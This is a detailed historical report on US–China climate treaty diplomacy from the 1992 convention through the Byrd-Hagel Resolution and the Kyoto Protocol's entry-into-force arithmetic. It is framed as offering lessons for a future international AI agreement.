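# US–China climate diplomacy from the Byrd-Hagel Resolution to the joint Paris ratification, and its lessons for an AI agreement

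## The treaty rules and the dispute over who must cut emissions

The United States and China, the two largest emitters of greenhouse gases, have long negotiated over how far they will limit their emissions, both in United Nations talks and directly with each other. For much of that time, each government has made its own action depend on the other's. The US Senate set such a condition in the Byrd-Hagel Resolution of July 1997, and the United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that governments finished that December. The two countries joined a later treaty, the Paris Agreement, on the same day in September 2016. This history is relevant to artificial intelligence because an agreement to limit AI would probably have to include both countries, and neither is likely to accept limits alone.

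In this report, *mutual conditionality* means that each of two states acts, or stays bound, only if the other does. A *holdout* is a state whose refusal to join stops a treaty from taking effect or makes others unwilling to join.

### The 1992 convention and its list

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in New York on 9 May 1992 and opened it for signature at the Rio Earth Summit that June. It was the first climate treaty, according to the International Institute for Environment and Development's *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC*. Its objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that prevents dangerous interference with the climate. It is called a framework convention because it contains general duties and a procedure for adding protocols, which are further treaties that can set numerical targets. Only parties to the convention may join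 a protocol, and each protocol has its own conditions for taking effect.

Article 4 of the convention (United Nations, 1992) sets two levels of duties. Every party must compile an inventory of its emissions, run a national programme to limit climate change, and cooperate on technology and research. The industrialised countries listed in Annex I must also adopt policies that limit their emissions and report on them in detail, "with the aim of returning" emissions to 1990 levels. The date for doing so, the end of the decade, appears in a different subparagraph from the 1990 level, and neither subparagraph plainly requires these countries to reach that level.

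The original Annex I list has 35 countries on it, plus the European Economic Community. Eleven were former communist states in transition to a market economy. The other 24, including the United States, also appear in Annex II, whose members must help pay for what developing countries do under the convention. China, India, Brazil and South Korea are on neither list. Any change to the lists requires the approval of the country concerned. A country outside Annex I may volunteer for the Annex I duties by notifying the UN.

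The list is based on the principle of *common but differentiated responsibilities*, which means that all states must act on climate, but not equally. Article 3 states this principle and, as a consequence, that developed countries "should take the lead".

### The case for each side in numbers

How far US responsibility for emissions exceeds China's depends heavily on how emissions are counted. In 1990, the United States emitted about 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and China emitted about half that. China had more than four times as many people, so the gap per person was wider, about ten to one, with roughly 20 tonnes per person in the United States and 2 in China. Cumulative US emissions since the start of industrialisation were at least five times China's.

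China and other developing countries based their case on accumulated and per-person emissions. The convention's preamble adopts much of that case, stating that developed countries produced the largest share of historical and current emissions, that emissions per person in developing countries were still relatively low, and that developing countries' share of global emissions would grow as they met their social and development needs.

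American senators drew the opposite conclusion from the same expected growth. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), the formal name of the Byrd-Hagel Resolution, counts 129 developing-country parties, including China, and forecasts that their emissions would pass those of the United States and the other OECD countries (a group of rich market economies) as early as 2015. In the senators' view, a treaty that exempted developing countries could not solve the problem and might also move jobs and trade to them. The forecast compares two blocs, so it does not show what China alone would emit. It does show why 1990 emissions did not settle the matter for the senators, since a limit on emissions governs future years and most of the expected growth lay outside Annex I.

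I see no single measure on which the two sides were disagreeing about facts.

The United States and China disagreed over whether past or future emissions should determine who must cut. Both positions are compatible with the treaty's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which does not specify how much countries' obligations should differ or when the difference should end.

The 1992 convention also contains a one-way condition. Under Article 4.7, how far developing countries carry out their commitments depends on whether developed countries deliver the promised money and technology. No matching clause lets a developed country such as the United States do less if a developing country fails to act.

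### The Berlin Mandate of 1995

The parties met for the first time in Berlin from 28 March to 7 April 1995, with 117 of them present. The hardest question was whether the existing commitments were adequate, according to *Summary report, 28 March* (1995) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks. The parties decided that the commitments were inadequate. Sweden's chief negotiator, who chaired the working group on the subject, recalls in ecbi's *Process and Substance* that the conference adopted the result in the early hours of the last day.

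That decision, the Berlin Mandate, set the terms for the next treaty. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000), a history written for the UN climate secretariat, quotes the mandate's main provisions. Negotiators were to strengthen the commitments of Annex I Parties and set numerical objectives for limiting and reducing their emissions. The process would "not introduce any new commitments" for all other Parties. The target years under discussion included 2005, 2010 and 2020, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

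The exemption had limits. Developing countries kept their general duties under Article 4.1, and the parties agreed to keep advancing them. The Mandate also did not rule out commitments for China in a later treaty. But before anyone had settled what the rich countries would do, it excluded such commitments from the negotiation that led to the Kyoto Protocol.

The United States, together with Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had pressed for commitments from the larger developing countries, naming Brazil, South Korea, Malaysia and China, according to *COP 1*, a web history that draws on a doctoral thesis by Cordes Holland. Developing countries refused. India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1* lists their reasons: the historical responsibility of the Annex I countries, the priority of development and ending poverty, and their lesser ability to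 pay. The US government still accepted the outcome, and so entered the Kyoto talks under a mandate that excluded the commitments it had asked for.

### How a state joins a treaty

A treaty passes through several stages before it binds anyone, and a government can stop at any of them. Negotiators first *adopt* the text, which fixes its wording, and governments then *sign* it. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not bind a state to its terms. The state must still refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*.

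The next step is *ratification*, the state's formal consent to be bound. Some governments use "acceptance" or "approval" instead, typically where their constitution does not require the head of state to ratify. The legal effect is the same, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*. The state then *deposits* the formal document with the treaty's custodian, which for the climate convention is the UN Secretary-General. A vote in a national legislature counts towards bringing the treaty into force only after this deposit.

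The last stage is *entry into force*, when the treaty becomes binding on the states that have joined. Most large treaties have an *entry-into-force threshold*, the number of states, and often the share of emissions, that must join first. The 1992 convention was to enter into force on the ninetieth day after the fiftieth deposit. The United Nations recorded that day as 21 March 1994, so the fiftieth deposit was made on 21 December 1993. No large emitter could delay the convention by itself, because any fifty states were enough.

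A threshold also protects states that ratify early, because the treaty's main terms do not bind them until enough others have ratified.

### The Senate vote and the executive agreement

In the United States, the hard step is getting the Senate's approval, which comes before ratification. The Constitution requires the *advice and consent* of two-thirds of the senators present and voting. If all 100 vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can defeat it. If only 90 vote, 60 votes are enough to approve it.

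A treaty can stall at several points before that vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a report from the research arm of Congress, explains that the president submits the treaty and it goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which may decline to act. The treaty then stays with the committee from one Congress to the next until the Senate disposes of it or agrees to return it. If it reaches the floor, senators can attach reservations or statements of interpretation by simple majority. If the Senate approves the treaty, the president, not the Senate, may then ratify it. A president who expects to lose the vote may also never submit the treaty.

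The Senate approved the 1992 convention. For later agreements, presidents had another possible route, the *executive agreement*, which a president can join without the Senate's two-thirds vote. Some executive agreements still involve Congress. Both chambers approve a congressional-executive agreement through the ordinary legislative process, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* describes. Executive agreements are common. The Congressional Research Service (2023) reports a scholarly estimate that treaties in the American sense have made up less than 7 percent of US international agreements since the Second World War era.

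In international law, "treaty" covers any binding agreement between states, so the same document can be a treaty internationally and an executive agreement under US law. Either way, it binds the United States under international law. The US classification affects whose consent the president needs at home and, for some agreements, whether Congress must pass a law before American courts can enforce them.

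### When a state can block a treaty

Once a threshold includes a share of emissions, large emitters acquire a power that they lacked under the 1992 convention. Let *T* be the share of emissions that a treaty's members must reach, and let *s* be the share of a state, or group of states, that stays out. Even if every other country joins, the members' share can be no more than 1 − *s*. The treaty fails to take effect when that falls short of *T*:

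1 − *s* < *T*, which is the same as *s* > 1 − *T*.

Any share above 1 − *T* is a *blocking share*, one large enough that the threshold cannot be met without its holder.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty takes effect only if its members produce at least 60 percent of emissions. Countries that together produce more than 40 percent can then block it by refusing to join. If country A produces 35 percent and country B produces 20 percent, A cannot block the treaty alone, because the other countries could still reach 65 percent. If A and B both refuse, the others have only 45 percent and the treaty does not take effect.

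A small country can also gain the power to block the treaty. Once A has definitely refused, the others have only 5 percentage points to spare, so a country with 6 percent of emissions can stop the treaty by itself, which it could not do while A was undecided. This gives a late joiner bargaining power out of proportion to its emissions.

The Kyoto and Paris thresholds for entry into force differ in whose emissions they count. If a threshold counts only the emissions of a listed group, a country outside the group has a share of zero. It can neither block the treaty nor help meet the threshold, even if it emits more than any member of the group.

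A high enough threshold can make A's and B's commitments conditional on each other even if the treaty doesn't say so. If *T* is 75 percent, and A has 30 percent and B has 28, each has more than the 25 percent needed to block entry into force, so neither is bound until the other has joined. This applies only to entry. If B later withdraws, A remains bound unless the treaty provides otherwise. Under the 1992 convention, for example, any party can leave on a year's notice after its first three years, and the others remain bound.

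The formula covers only a holdout's legal power to block the treaty. With a threshold of 60 percent, A cannot block it alone, but governments that compete with A for trade and investment may refuse to accept limits while A has none. If enough of them stay out, the treaty still fails. Lowering *T* removes a holdout's legal veto but does not solve this second problem, because the treaty can then take effect without the largest emitter.

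## The Senate's condition of July 1997

In the summer of 1997 the US Senate set out a condition, absent from the 1992 convention, that tied American commitments to those of developing countries. Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, introduced Senate Resolution 98 on 12 June, with Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, as chief cosponsor. According to the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 98* (1997), Byrd told the Senate that he had no desire to kill the treaty then under negotiation. He wanted senators to be "in on the takeoff, not just on the landing".

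By 25 July, the day of the vote, 65 senators had put their names to the resolution, nearly twice the 34 needed to defeat a treaty. The Senate adopted it by 95 to 0, with five senators not voting, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997). Three of those five were cosponsors.

### The text and its gaps

In the first of the resolution's two operative paragraphs, the Senate advised that the United States "should not be a signatory" to any new agreement under the convention, at Kyoto "or thereafter", that failed either of two tests.

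Under one test, an agreement that mandated new commitments for Annex I Parties to limit or reduce emissions also had to mandate "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries to limit or reduce theirs "within the same compliance period", the span of years in which countries must meet their targets. Under the other, the agreement must not result in "serious harm to the economy of the United States".

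Write *A* for "the agreement mandates new emission commitments for Annex I Parties", *D* for "it mandates specific, scheduled ones for developing countries in the same period", and *H* for "it seriously harms the US economy". The Senate opposed signature if

(*A* and not *D*) or *H*.

An agreement with no mandatory emission commitments for Annex I Parties therefore passes the first test whatever China does, because *A* is false. An agreement that binds China can still fail on cost. *D* depends on the agreement's wording, not on anyone's emissions. The resolution's mutual conditionality applied only to joining an agreement, so nothing in it would release the United States if China accepted a limit and then broke it.

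The senators listed what they would reject, but they did not promise to approve a treaty that bound China. A Chinese government considering an emissions limit therefore could not count on the United States joining in return.

The resolution's wording left much open. To "limit" emissions can mean letting them grow more slowly, so a developing country could meet the condition with a target above its current level. The Senate did not specify how large any commitment should be, or whether a treaty must bind all 129 developing countries or only the large emitters. "Same compliance period" could mean that all countries start together, or only that they all start before the period ends. The Senate also did not define "serious harm" or say who would judge it.

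In the second operative paragraph, the senators asked that any agreement sent to the Senate for advice and consent come with an explanation of the laws and regulations needed to carry it out, and an analysis of its "detailed financial costs" and other effects on the US economy. They did not expressly ask for an estimate of the climate damage the agreement would avoid.

As a "sense of the Senate" resolution, Byrd-Hagel was a nonbinding statement of opinion that needed only a simple majority to pass. President Clinton could still sign a treaty that failed its tests, and the senators who had voted for the resolution could still vote for that treaty. The resolution mattered because ratification would require the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and the vote showed the administration how senators felt about the draft.

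Official summaries of the condition already differed in 1997. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations sent the resolution to the floor with a report, *Conditions Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), which describes the first test as requiring an agreement to "include commitments" for developing countries. It omits the words "specific", "scheduled" and "same compliance period". The Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*, written before the Kyoto meeting, describes a call for all countries to meet scheduled reductions. This is stricter than the resolution, which allows limits as well as reductions.

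### The debate of 25 July

The Senate gave the resolution two hours of debate (Congressional Record, 1997). Pat Roberts of Kansas complained that he had two minutes to speak on a question affecting "every pocketbook in America". Hagel encouraged senators to put written statements in the record instead.

Hagel opened the debate by calling the need for the treaty "questionable". He told the Senate that scientists had not come close to establishing that there was a problem, quoted sceptical witnesses, and cited satellite data that appeared to show slight cooling. His objections went well beyond the resolution's two tests. He feared that a UN body might inspect or shut down American companies, and he asked how limits on fossil fuel would affect the armed forces.

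Byrd spoke next, also in support of the resolution, but he accepted most of what Hagel had just disputed. He believed that greenhouse gases were accumulating, that they were related to the warming, and that the evidence justified "taking some action and taking it now". He objected to the Berlin Mandate, which he called a "fundamental blunder" because it exempted developing countries from new commitments. He said the resolution certainly did not require identical targets from every country. Each country's commitment should suit its level of development, and the first commitments "could be relatively modest", rising later towards a fixed goal. The time frame might be five, seven or ten years.

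Byrd was firmer about timing. He insisted that developing countries accept binding commitments at Kyoto and start acting on them at once. He called the State Department's approach, a promise to negotiate later, "simply unacceptable". He wanted China and other large emitters to "grow in a smart way" by building cleaner plants from the start, because refitting dirty ones later would cost more.

John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, had not cosponsored the resolution and managed the other side's debate time, but he voted for it. He told the Senate that warming was under way and that the resolution concerned "how we will approach the question of reducing greenhouse gases, not whether". He thought it defied common sense to expect China and India to join through later negotiations.

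Kerry then interpreted the phrase "same compliance period" flexibly. He said developing countries should begin reducing emissions while the United States was reducing its own, and should accept a legally binding commitment by a definite date. But a country that lacked the money, technology or plans could take two, three or five years more, "or longer", to reach a particular goal, so long as it was making a good-faith effort. He argued that there was time for this flexibility because developing countries were forecast not to emit more than industrial ones until at least 2015. Other senators cited the same date as a reason for urgency.

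Kerry had the right to offer an amendment but chose not to. Instead, he, Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico and John Chafee of Rhode Island questioned Byrd in colloquies, floor exchanges that senators use to put an interpretation on record. Bingaman had worried that the words "new commitments" might require the same of Gambia as of the United States. Byrd assured him that they did not, and repeated that each country should make "unique and binding commitments of a pace and kind consistent with their industrialization". Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, went furthest in a written statement. He thought it was enough for developing countries to commit to measured reductions that began before the end of the treaty's compliance period, and considered this compatible with the Berlin Mandate. Kerry also saw no conflict with the Mandate, but Byrd contradicted him on the floor minutes later, and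 Kerry narrowed his claim.

Republican leaders read the same sentence differently. Trent Lott, the majority leader, took it to require developing countries to accept "the same regulations at the same time in the same treaty". Mitch McConnell of Kentucky asked what incentive other nations would have to negotiate later if they did not accept the same emission levels and timetables now. Jon Kyl of Arizona was troubled that the wording left the matter open, since a treaty could put every country on one timetable while giving rich countries hard targets and developing countries easy ones. He presumed that many supporters of the resolution opposed any legally binding limit on the United States.

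James Inhofe of Oklahoma supported the resolution and promised to oppose ratification "regardless". Patty Murray of Washington also voted for it, but she supported a negotiated treaty and thought the resolution would strengthen the American bargaining position.

The resolution did not mention emissions trading, in which a country that finds cuts expensive pays for cuts elsewhere, and its two sponsors disagreed about it. Byrd, along with Kerry, wanted American negotiators to explore trading, partly because European governments planned to divide their own target among themselves. Hagel said on the record that he opposed trading in "any sort or form".

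The condition gave both supporters and opponents of a treaty a reason to vote yes. Supporters could treat it as a demand to press on China, while opponents could expect China to refuse, in which case the condition worked as a veto. Byrd was open about this and advised colleagues to read the resolving clause, because "That is where we come together." Timothy Wirth, the State Department official in charge of the negotiations, had called Byrd's resolution "largely on the button", according to Max Baucus of Montana, although Hagel described it as a rejection of the position Wirth was negotiating.

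The 95 votes are therefore good evidence that the Senate disliked a treaty that exempted China, but we can infer little from them about what treaty it would have accepted. If China had agreed to a modest binding limit in 1997, Byrd and Kerry might have backed the treaty. But nobody counted how many of the 95 would have joined Inhofe in voting against it, and 34 votes would have been enough to block ratification.

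Opponents of later agreements kept using the strict reading. At a hearing six weeks before the climate conference in The Hague, a senator who had attended the Kyoto talks said that the Kyoto Protocol "directly conflicts with" the Senate's baseline (*Senate Hearing 106-808*). Before the Copenhagen conference of 2009, *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, treated the resolution as a test that any new agreement had to pass.

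### The cost estimates

Much of the debate turned on the second test, serious harm. Senators quoted figures that differed widely, and seldom explained where they came from.

| Estimate | Attributed to | Cited by |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth lower by 1 percent a year, later 3 percent | Charles River Associates, a consulting firm | Hagel |
| GDP lower by 3.3 percent, with 250,000 jobs lost | Charles River Associates | Jack Kemp, in an article that Hagel put in the record |
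| GDP lower by 2 to 3 percent | DRI/McGraw-Hill, a forecasting firm | McConnell |
| 1.25 to 1.5 million jobs lost | AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation | Hagel, McConnell, Thomas |
| 600,000 jobs lost each year | "Preliminary estimates", no author named | Ford |
| 200,000 jobs lost in chemicals and 100,000 in steel | Argonne National Laboratory, for the Department of Energy | Murkowski |

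These numbers can't be compared directly, because some cover the whole economy and others a few industries, some are totals and others yearly losses, and they are based on different assumed treaties. Hagel also probably misstated the Charles River result. Losing one percentage point of growth every year would leave the economy about 9 percent smaller after a decade, but Kemp cited a 3.3 percent fall in GDP from the same firm. This suggests that Hagel reported a reduction in the economy's size as a reduction in its yearly growth. No senator who cited the AFL-CIO's number explained how the federation had reached it.

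Hagel introduced Charles River Associates as "a leading economic modeling firm" but did not mention its clients. *Weaponizing economics* (Franta 2021) traces a group of economic consultants whom the petroleum industry hired from the 1990s to the 2010s to estimate the cost of climate policies. Franta found that their models inflated costs and left out benefits, and that the results were often presented to the public as independent work. In a post for the London School of Economics, he identifies their firm as Charles River Associates.

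In the months before Kyoto, for example, the oil company Mobil claimed in newspaper advertisements that limiting emissions would cost $200 to $580 per ton of carbon, citing a new Charles River study (Franta 2017). Mobil did not mention that the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, had paid for the study. For comparison, Roberts told the Senate that Janet Yellen, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, had testified that a tax of $100 per ton would bring US emissions back to 1990 levels. The two figures may assume different targets and dates.

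Funding alone does not make an estimate wrong, and Hagel's figures may have come from other work by the firm. W. David Montgomery, the firm's vice president, who co-wrote the study that Mobil advertised, had testified to Hagel's subcommittee in June. A more serious criticism is that, according to Franta's LSE post, the models assumed that the economy without climate policy was already optimal. In such a model, any limit on emissions must lower output or leave it unchanged, because a constraint cannot improve on an optimum. The model can estimate the size of the loss, but its finding that there is a loss comes from the assumption. And a calculation that omits the damage from warming cannot show whether the policy is worth its cost.

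Past forecasts gave some reason to doubt predictions of high costs. Baucus reminded the Senate that the 1990 programme for trading sulphur dioxide permits had cut that pollutant at less than a tenth of the cost industry had predicted. Chafee pointed out that carbon dioxide was a harder case because, unlike other pollutants, it could not be filtered from exhaust with any equipment that then existed.

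The administration had little to counter these numbers. It had promised its own economic model for more than a year, but gave up on it the week before the vote. Hagel called this "absolutely stunning". Byrd was more patient. He noted that officials had not yet chosen the policies whose costs they were supposed to estimate, but he too thought the public needed to know what a treaty would require of it.

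### Factories moving abroad

An argument about *carbon leakage* linked the Senate's two tests. Leakage is the rise in emissions elsewhere that a climate policy causes by raising costs at home. If an American steelmaker must pay to emit and a Chinese one need not, production may shift to China. The United States would then lose jobs, and global emissions would fall by less than US emissions. Byrd warned in June that developing countries would harbour "industrial fugitives".

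The best evidence before the Senate was the Argonne study. Frank Murkowski of Alaska said it had found that 20 to 30 percent of the basic chemical industry could move to developing countries over 15 to 30 years, steel output could fall by 30 percent, and every primary aluminium plant in the country could close by 2010. Hagel quoted a draft report for the Department of Energy, apparently the same study, on six heavy industries: refining, chemicals, paper, steel, aluminium and cement. The report concluded that the main effect of the policy would be to "redistribute output, employment, and emissions" to countries outside the agreement. Byrd called the Argonne work preliminary and its bleakest result a worst case.

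Wendell Ford of Kentucky went much further, telling the Senate that developing countries would make up every ton cut in rich countries "and then some". The leakage rate is the rise in emissions abroad that a policy causes, divided by the cut it produces at home. At a rate of 20 percent, a cut of 100 tons still removes 80 tons from the world total. Ford's claim would be true only if the rate were above 100 percent, and the Argonne findings don't support that for a whole economy. Aluminium smelters can move abroad, but the power stations that supply American homes and the cars on American roads mostly can't.

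Ford and others also confused leakage with the rise in emissions that would come as China grew richer, with or without a treaty. That rise meant cuts by rich countries alone would not be enough, but only leakage would partly undo those cuts.

The senators were right that China's emissions would grow quickly, but they underestimated how quickly. Hagel, Byrd and Lott all expected China's emissions to pass those of the United States by about 2015, a forecast Murkowski attributed to the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency. China's carbon dioxide emissions passed those of the United States around 2006. The argument that a treaty without China would miss a large and growing part of the problem was therefore stronger than its advocates knew. The earlier date does not show that negotiators could have obtained a binding limit on China in 1997, and it does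 not affect the argument about emissions per person.

Kyl's worry about easy targets points to a problem with the Senate's condition. A limit on China would keep factories from moving there only if it raised the cost of emitting there. The limit that Byrd and Kerry described, modest at first and fitted to China's development, might have been higher than what China expected to emit anyway, in which case it would have raised no costs for years. But China was far more likely to refuse a limit strict enough to protect American steelworkers. Byrd's version could still have had some value, because new factories would have used up China's allowance and made the limit constrain it sooner.

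### Whether the Senate contradicted the 1992 convention

One could object that the Senate had already settled this matter in 1992, when it approved a convention under which developed countries "should take the lead". But five years later it called the exemption of developing countries "environmentally flawed".

The sponsors answered that the earlier bargain was different. When Byrd introduced the resolution, he said the convention had called on *all* signatories to limit their emissions voluntarily, and the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations likewise called the Annex I target of 1990 levels non-binding. The administration now wanted legally binding limits. The Senate had never approved such limits or the exemption for developing countries, which came from the Berlin Mandate. Kyl complained that the administration had never submitted the Mandate for approval.

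The sponsors had the stronger legal argument. Nothing in the convention required the Senate to accept a later protocol or guaranteed that every later protocol would exempt developing countries. But Byrd's summary left out the heavier duties that the convention gave to Annex I countries.

Whether the resolution also broke with the convention's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities depends on which senator's reading one adopts. Lott's reading, with the same rules for everyone at the same time, leaves little of the principle. Byrd's keeps the principle but narrows it, since rich countries could still lead by cutting more but no longer by going first.

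The United States was also in a weak position to complain that others were doing too little, because senators expected it to miss its own voluntary target for 2000 by 10 to 13 percent. Byrd conceded in the Congressional Record that most nations, "ourselves included", had failed to act on their 1992 goals. He took this as proof that voluntary goals did not work and that the next ones should bind every country. A developing country could as easily conclude that the rich countries had not yet taken the lead as promised, and that it had no reason to accept a binding limit until they did.

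## Kyoto without the United States, 1997–2008

President Clinton gave his own version of the condition in a speech at the National Geographic Society in Washington on 22 October 1997, three months after the Senate vote. The last main round of talks before Kyoto opened in Bonn the same day. According to the White House's *Remarks by the President on Global Climate Change* (1997), he offered a binding commitment to return US emissions to 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, and to go below them in the next five years. But he said the United States would not accept binding obligations "unless key developing nations meaningfully participate in this effort".

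Clinton's condition was looser than the Senate's. "Key" nations could mean China, India and a few others, and "meaningful" participation did not have to mean a scheduled numerical limit. The Senate had also advised against signing an unsatisfactory treaty, whereas Clinton ruled out only ratifying one, so he could sign a treaty that failed his condition without breaking his word. The vague wording gave his negotiators flexibility, but developing countries could not tell what would satisfy him.

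In the same speech he conceded much of the developing countries' case, acknowledging that the United States had less than 5 percent of the world's people but produced more than 25 percent of its greenhouse gas emissions, and that it had missed its earlier voluntary goal. His domestic plan was modest. It proposed up to $5 billion in tax cuts and research spending over five years, and a national emissions trading system only after a decade.

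Several developing countries reacted angrily. A Tanzanian delegate told Oil & Gas Journal that the American demand went beyond the Berlin Mandate and was "totally unacceptable" (*Clinton's surprise for Kyoto hints of climate change policy shift*). The Mandate's text, which the United States had accepted, supported his objection. Meanwhile, the European Union was pressing the United States to do more, calling for a 15 percent cut from 1990 levels.

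### China and the voluntary article

The United States had sought commitments from developing countries before the Byrd-Hagel Resolution. Depledge records that it raised later commitments for them in position papers in 1996 and had proposed treaty language by February 1997. Under that proposal, the parties would adopt binding provisions by 2005 to give every country a quantitative emissions obligation. Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks, judged that this idea, which negotiators called "evolution", fell outside the Berlin Mandate, and he kept it out of his draft.

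New Zealand went further in one respect by proposing text that made any Annex I commitments beyond those in the Kyoto treaty conditional on action by the other countries. On 5 December it asked the full Kyoto conference to start a review in 1998 and to set binding commitments by 2002, to start after 2014, for everyone except the least developed countries. Forty-six delegations spoke, and most of the comments were strong objections from countries outside Annex I. The conference never formally returned to the idea.

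A milder proposal came closer to success. Estrada had drafted an article under which a country outside Annex I could choose to take on a target, with its own level and timing. The 1992 convention already let such countries volunteer for Annex I duties, but Estrada thought that route too rigid for a growing economy, because it would hold a newcomer's emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

The G-77 and China, the bloc in which developing countries negotiate, asked Estrada to delete the article. Although the article was optional, it could expose developing countries to pressure to volunteer, and the American and New Zealand proposals indicated that this pressure would likely come from richer countries. The EU suggested Mexico and South Korea as candidates, and both objected to being singled out. The Alliance of Small Island States, whose earlier proposal Estrada had built on, complained that others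 had used it in ways the group never intended.

The article stayed in the draft until the last night. Of 27 speakers, 14 broadly opposed it and 13 broadly supported it. One of the supporters, the delegate of Samoa, spoke for 36 island and coastal states. Estrada ruled that there was no consensus and deleted the article. At about 8:15 in the morning, Argentina asked to discuss voluntary commitments on another occasion. The United States supported the request, but China and Saudi Arabia objected.

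China therefore refused a binding limit, a voluntary clause that would have required nothing of it, and later even a conversation about such a clause. Because the clause was voluntary, it would not have met the Senate's first test, but it might have given Clinton something to describe as meaningful participation.

### The 7 percent target

The American delegation accepted a deeper emissions cut in Kyoto than it had argued for. It had pushed for a return to 1990 levels until Vice President Al Gore arrived and told it to show more flexibility, according to *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto Protocol* (Hovi, Sprinz and Bang, 2010). The final treaty set the US limit for 2008–2012 at 7 percent below its 1990 emissions. One German interviewee said Gore's intervention had convinced European delegations that they "could strike a deal on their own terms".

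This was a major concession for a government that needed a commitment from China. The countries demanding a deeper American cut were mostly European, and they could not deliver that commitment in exchange. The United States did win emissions trading, credit for projects in other countries, and coverage of six greenhouse gases, all of which it wanted. It won almost nothing on participation by developing countries. Stuart Eizenstat, who led the delegation, called this "perhaps the single disappointment and regret" in remarks printed by The Planning Report (1997). Clinton (1997) told reporters that he wished the agreement were "a little stronger on developing nations' participation", but also called it a huge first step.

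The Kyoto Protocol clearly failed the Senate's first test, regardless of its cost, because it set binding limits only for Annex I Parties.

### Argentina's offer and the American signature

After Kyoto, the administration sought the missing commitments from developing countries one at a time. It promoted voluntary targets indexed to economic growth in meetings with several of them, including China, without immediate success. The first progress came in November 1998 at the next climate conference, in Buenos Aires. Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, announced that his country would adopt a target, and Kazakhstan also offered to take on commitments. The United States signed the Protocol on 12 November, within 24 hours of Menem's statement, as Hovi and colleagues note.

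Over the next year Argentina worked with American advisers on a target linked to *carbon intensity*, or emissions per unit of economic output. Emissions can still rise under such a target. If output grows by 30 percent and intensity falls by 10 percent, emissions rise by 17 percent (1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17). The target was the kind of modest, growing limit Byrd had described on the Senate floor. But Argentina produced less than 1 percent of the world's carbon dioxide, and the parties had deleted the article that would have given its offer a place in the treaty. The administration may have hoped that China would follow Argentina, but China did not.

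Clinton never sent the Protocol to the Senate. A former official told Hovi and colleagues that the White House would not submit it without commitments from key developing countries, "because we knew it was going to be shredded". Signing it was consistent with Clinton's condition of October 1997, since the signature did not bind the United States to any cut, but it went against the Senate's advice.

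### Bush's rejection

During the 2000 campaign, George W. Bush opposed Kyoto but promised legislation to limit carbon dioxide and three other pollutants. He abandoned that promise on 13 March 2001 in a reply to four Republican senators, including Hagel. In the reply, published by the White House as *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (2001), he opposed the Protocol because it exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would cause "serious harm to the U.S. economy". These two objections match the resolution's two tests, the second almost word for word. He added that the Senate's 95–0 vote showed a clear consensus that Kyoto was unfair and ineffective. On 28 March he announced that the United States would not implement the treaty, according to Coon's *Why President Bush Is Right to Abandon the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), a Heritage Foundation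 paper that supported the decision.

Two of these claims need qualifying. The Senate voted in July 1997, more than four months before the Protocol was adopted, so it could not have been judging the finished treaty. The figure of "80 percent of the world" refers to population, and countries outside Annex I had a much smaller share of emissions. The Annex I countries in Kyoto's official table emitted about 13.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990, or 3.7 billion tonnes of carbon. Depledge describes 3 billion tonnes of carbon as just under half the world total, which puts the Annex I share at roughly 60 percent. Kyoto therefore covered the countries that emitted most of the world's carbon dioxide in 1990, though their share would shrink in later years.

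In the letter, Bush also raised objections that a Chinese emissions limit would not have removed. He refused to limit carbon dioxide from American power plants, a purely domestic measure, citing higher electricity prices, energy shortages in California and other western states, incomplete science and a lack of commercial technology for capturing the gas.

### Russia's blocking share

The Protocol could still take effect, but it needed 55 parties, including Annex I Parties that together had produced at least 55 percent of Annex I carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Any group of Annex I countries with more than 45 percent of those emissions could therefore block it. The table that the UNFCCC published for this purpose lists the United States at 36.1 percent, Russia at 17.4 and Japan at 8.5. The 15 countries then in the European Union add up to 24.2 percent.

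| Annex I Parties staying out | Share the others can reach | Can the treaty take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| United States and Japan | 55.3% | Yes, barely |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | Yes |
| United States, Australia and Japan | 53.2% | No |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |
| Russia and the EU | 58.4% | Yes |

Estrada deliberately set the threshold low enough that the United States could not block the treaty alone. When Japan and Canada asked for 75 percent, he insisted on a footnote warning ministers that this would give one party a veto. The G-77 and China wanted no more than 50 percent, and Estrada settled on 55. In the final session Canada asked for 65 and Japan for 60, and he refused both. Canada's figure would also have given the United States a veto, because the other countries in the published table accounted for only 63.9 percent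 of emissions. Japan's would have left them 3.9 points to spare without the United States, so Russia, Japan, Germany or the United Kingdom could each then have stopped the treaty. At 55 percent, the United States could still block the treaty together with either Russia or the EU. Depledge says that any two of these three largest emitters could do so, but by the table's figures Russia and the EU together fell short.

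China's emissions did not count in this test, so China could not help replace the missing American share. The United States had wanted a threshold based on global emissions, and an early draft by Estrada used one. But developing countries had not officially reported their emissions, as noted in a technical review before Kyoto, and negotiators settled on Annex I figures. China could still count as one of the 55 required parties, but the treaty already had 55 when China joined in August 2002.

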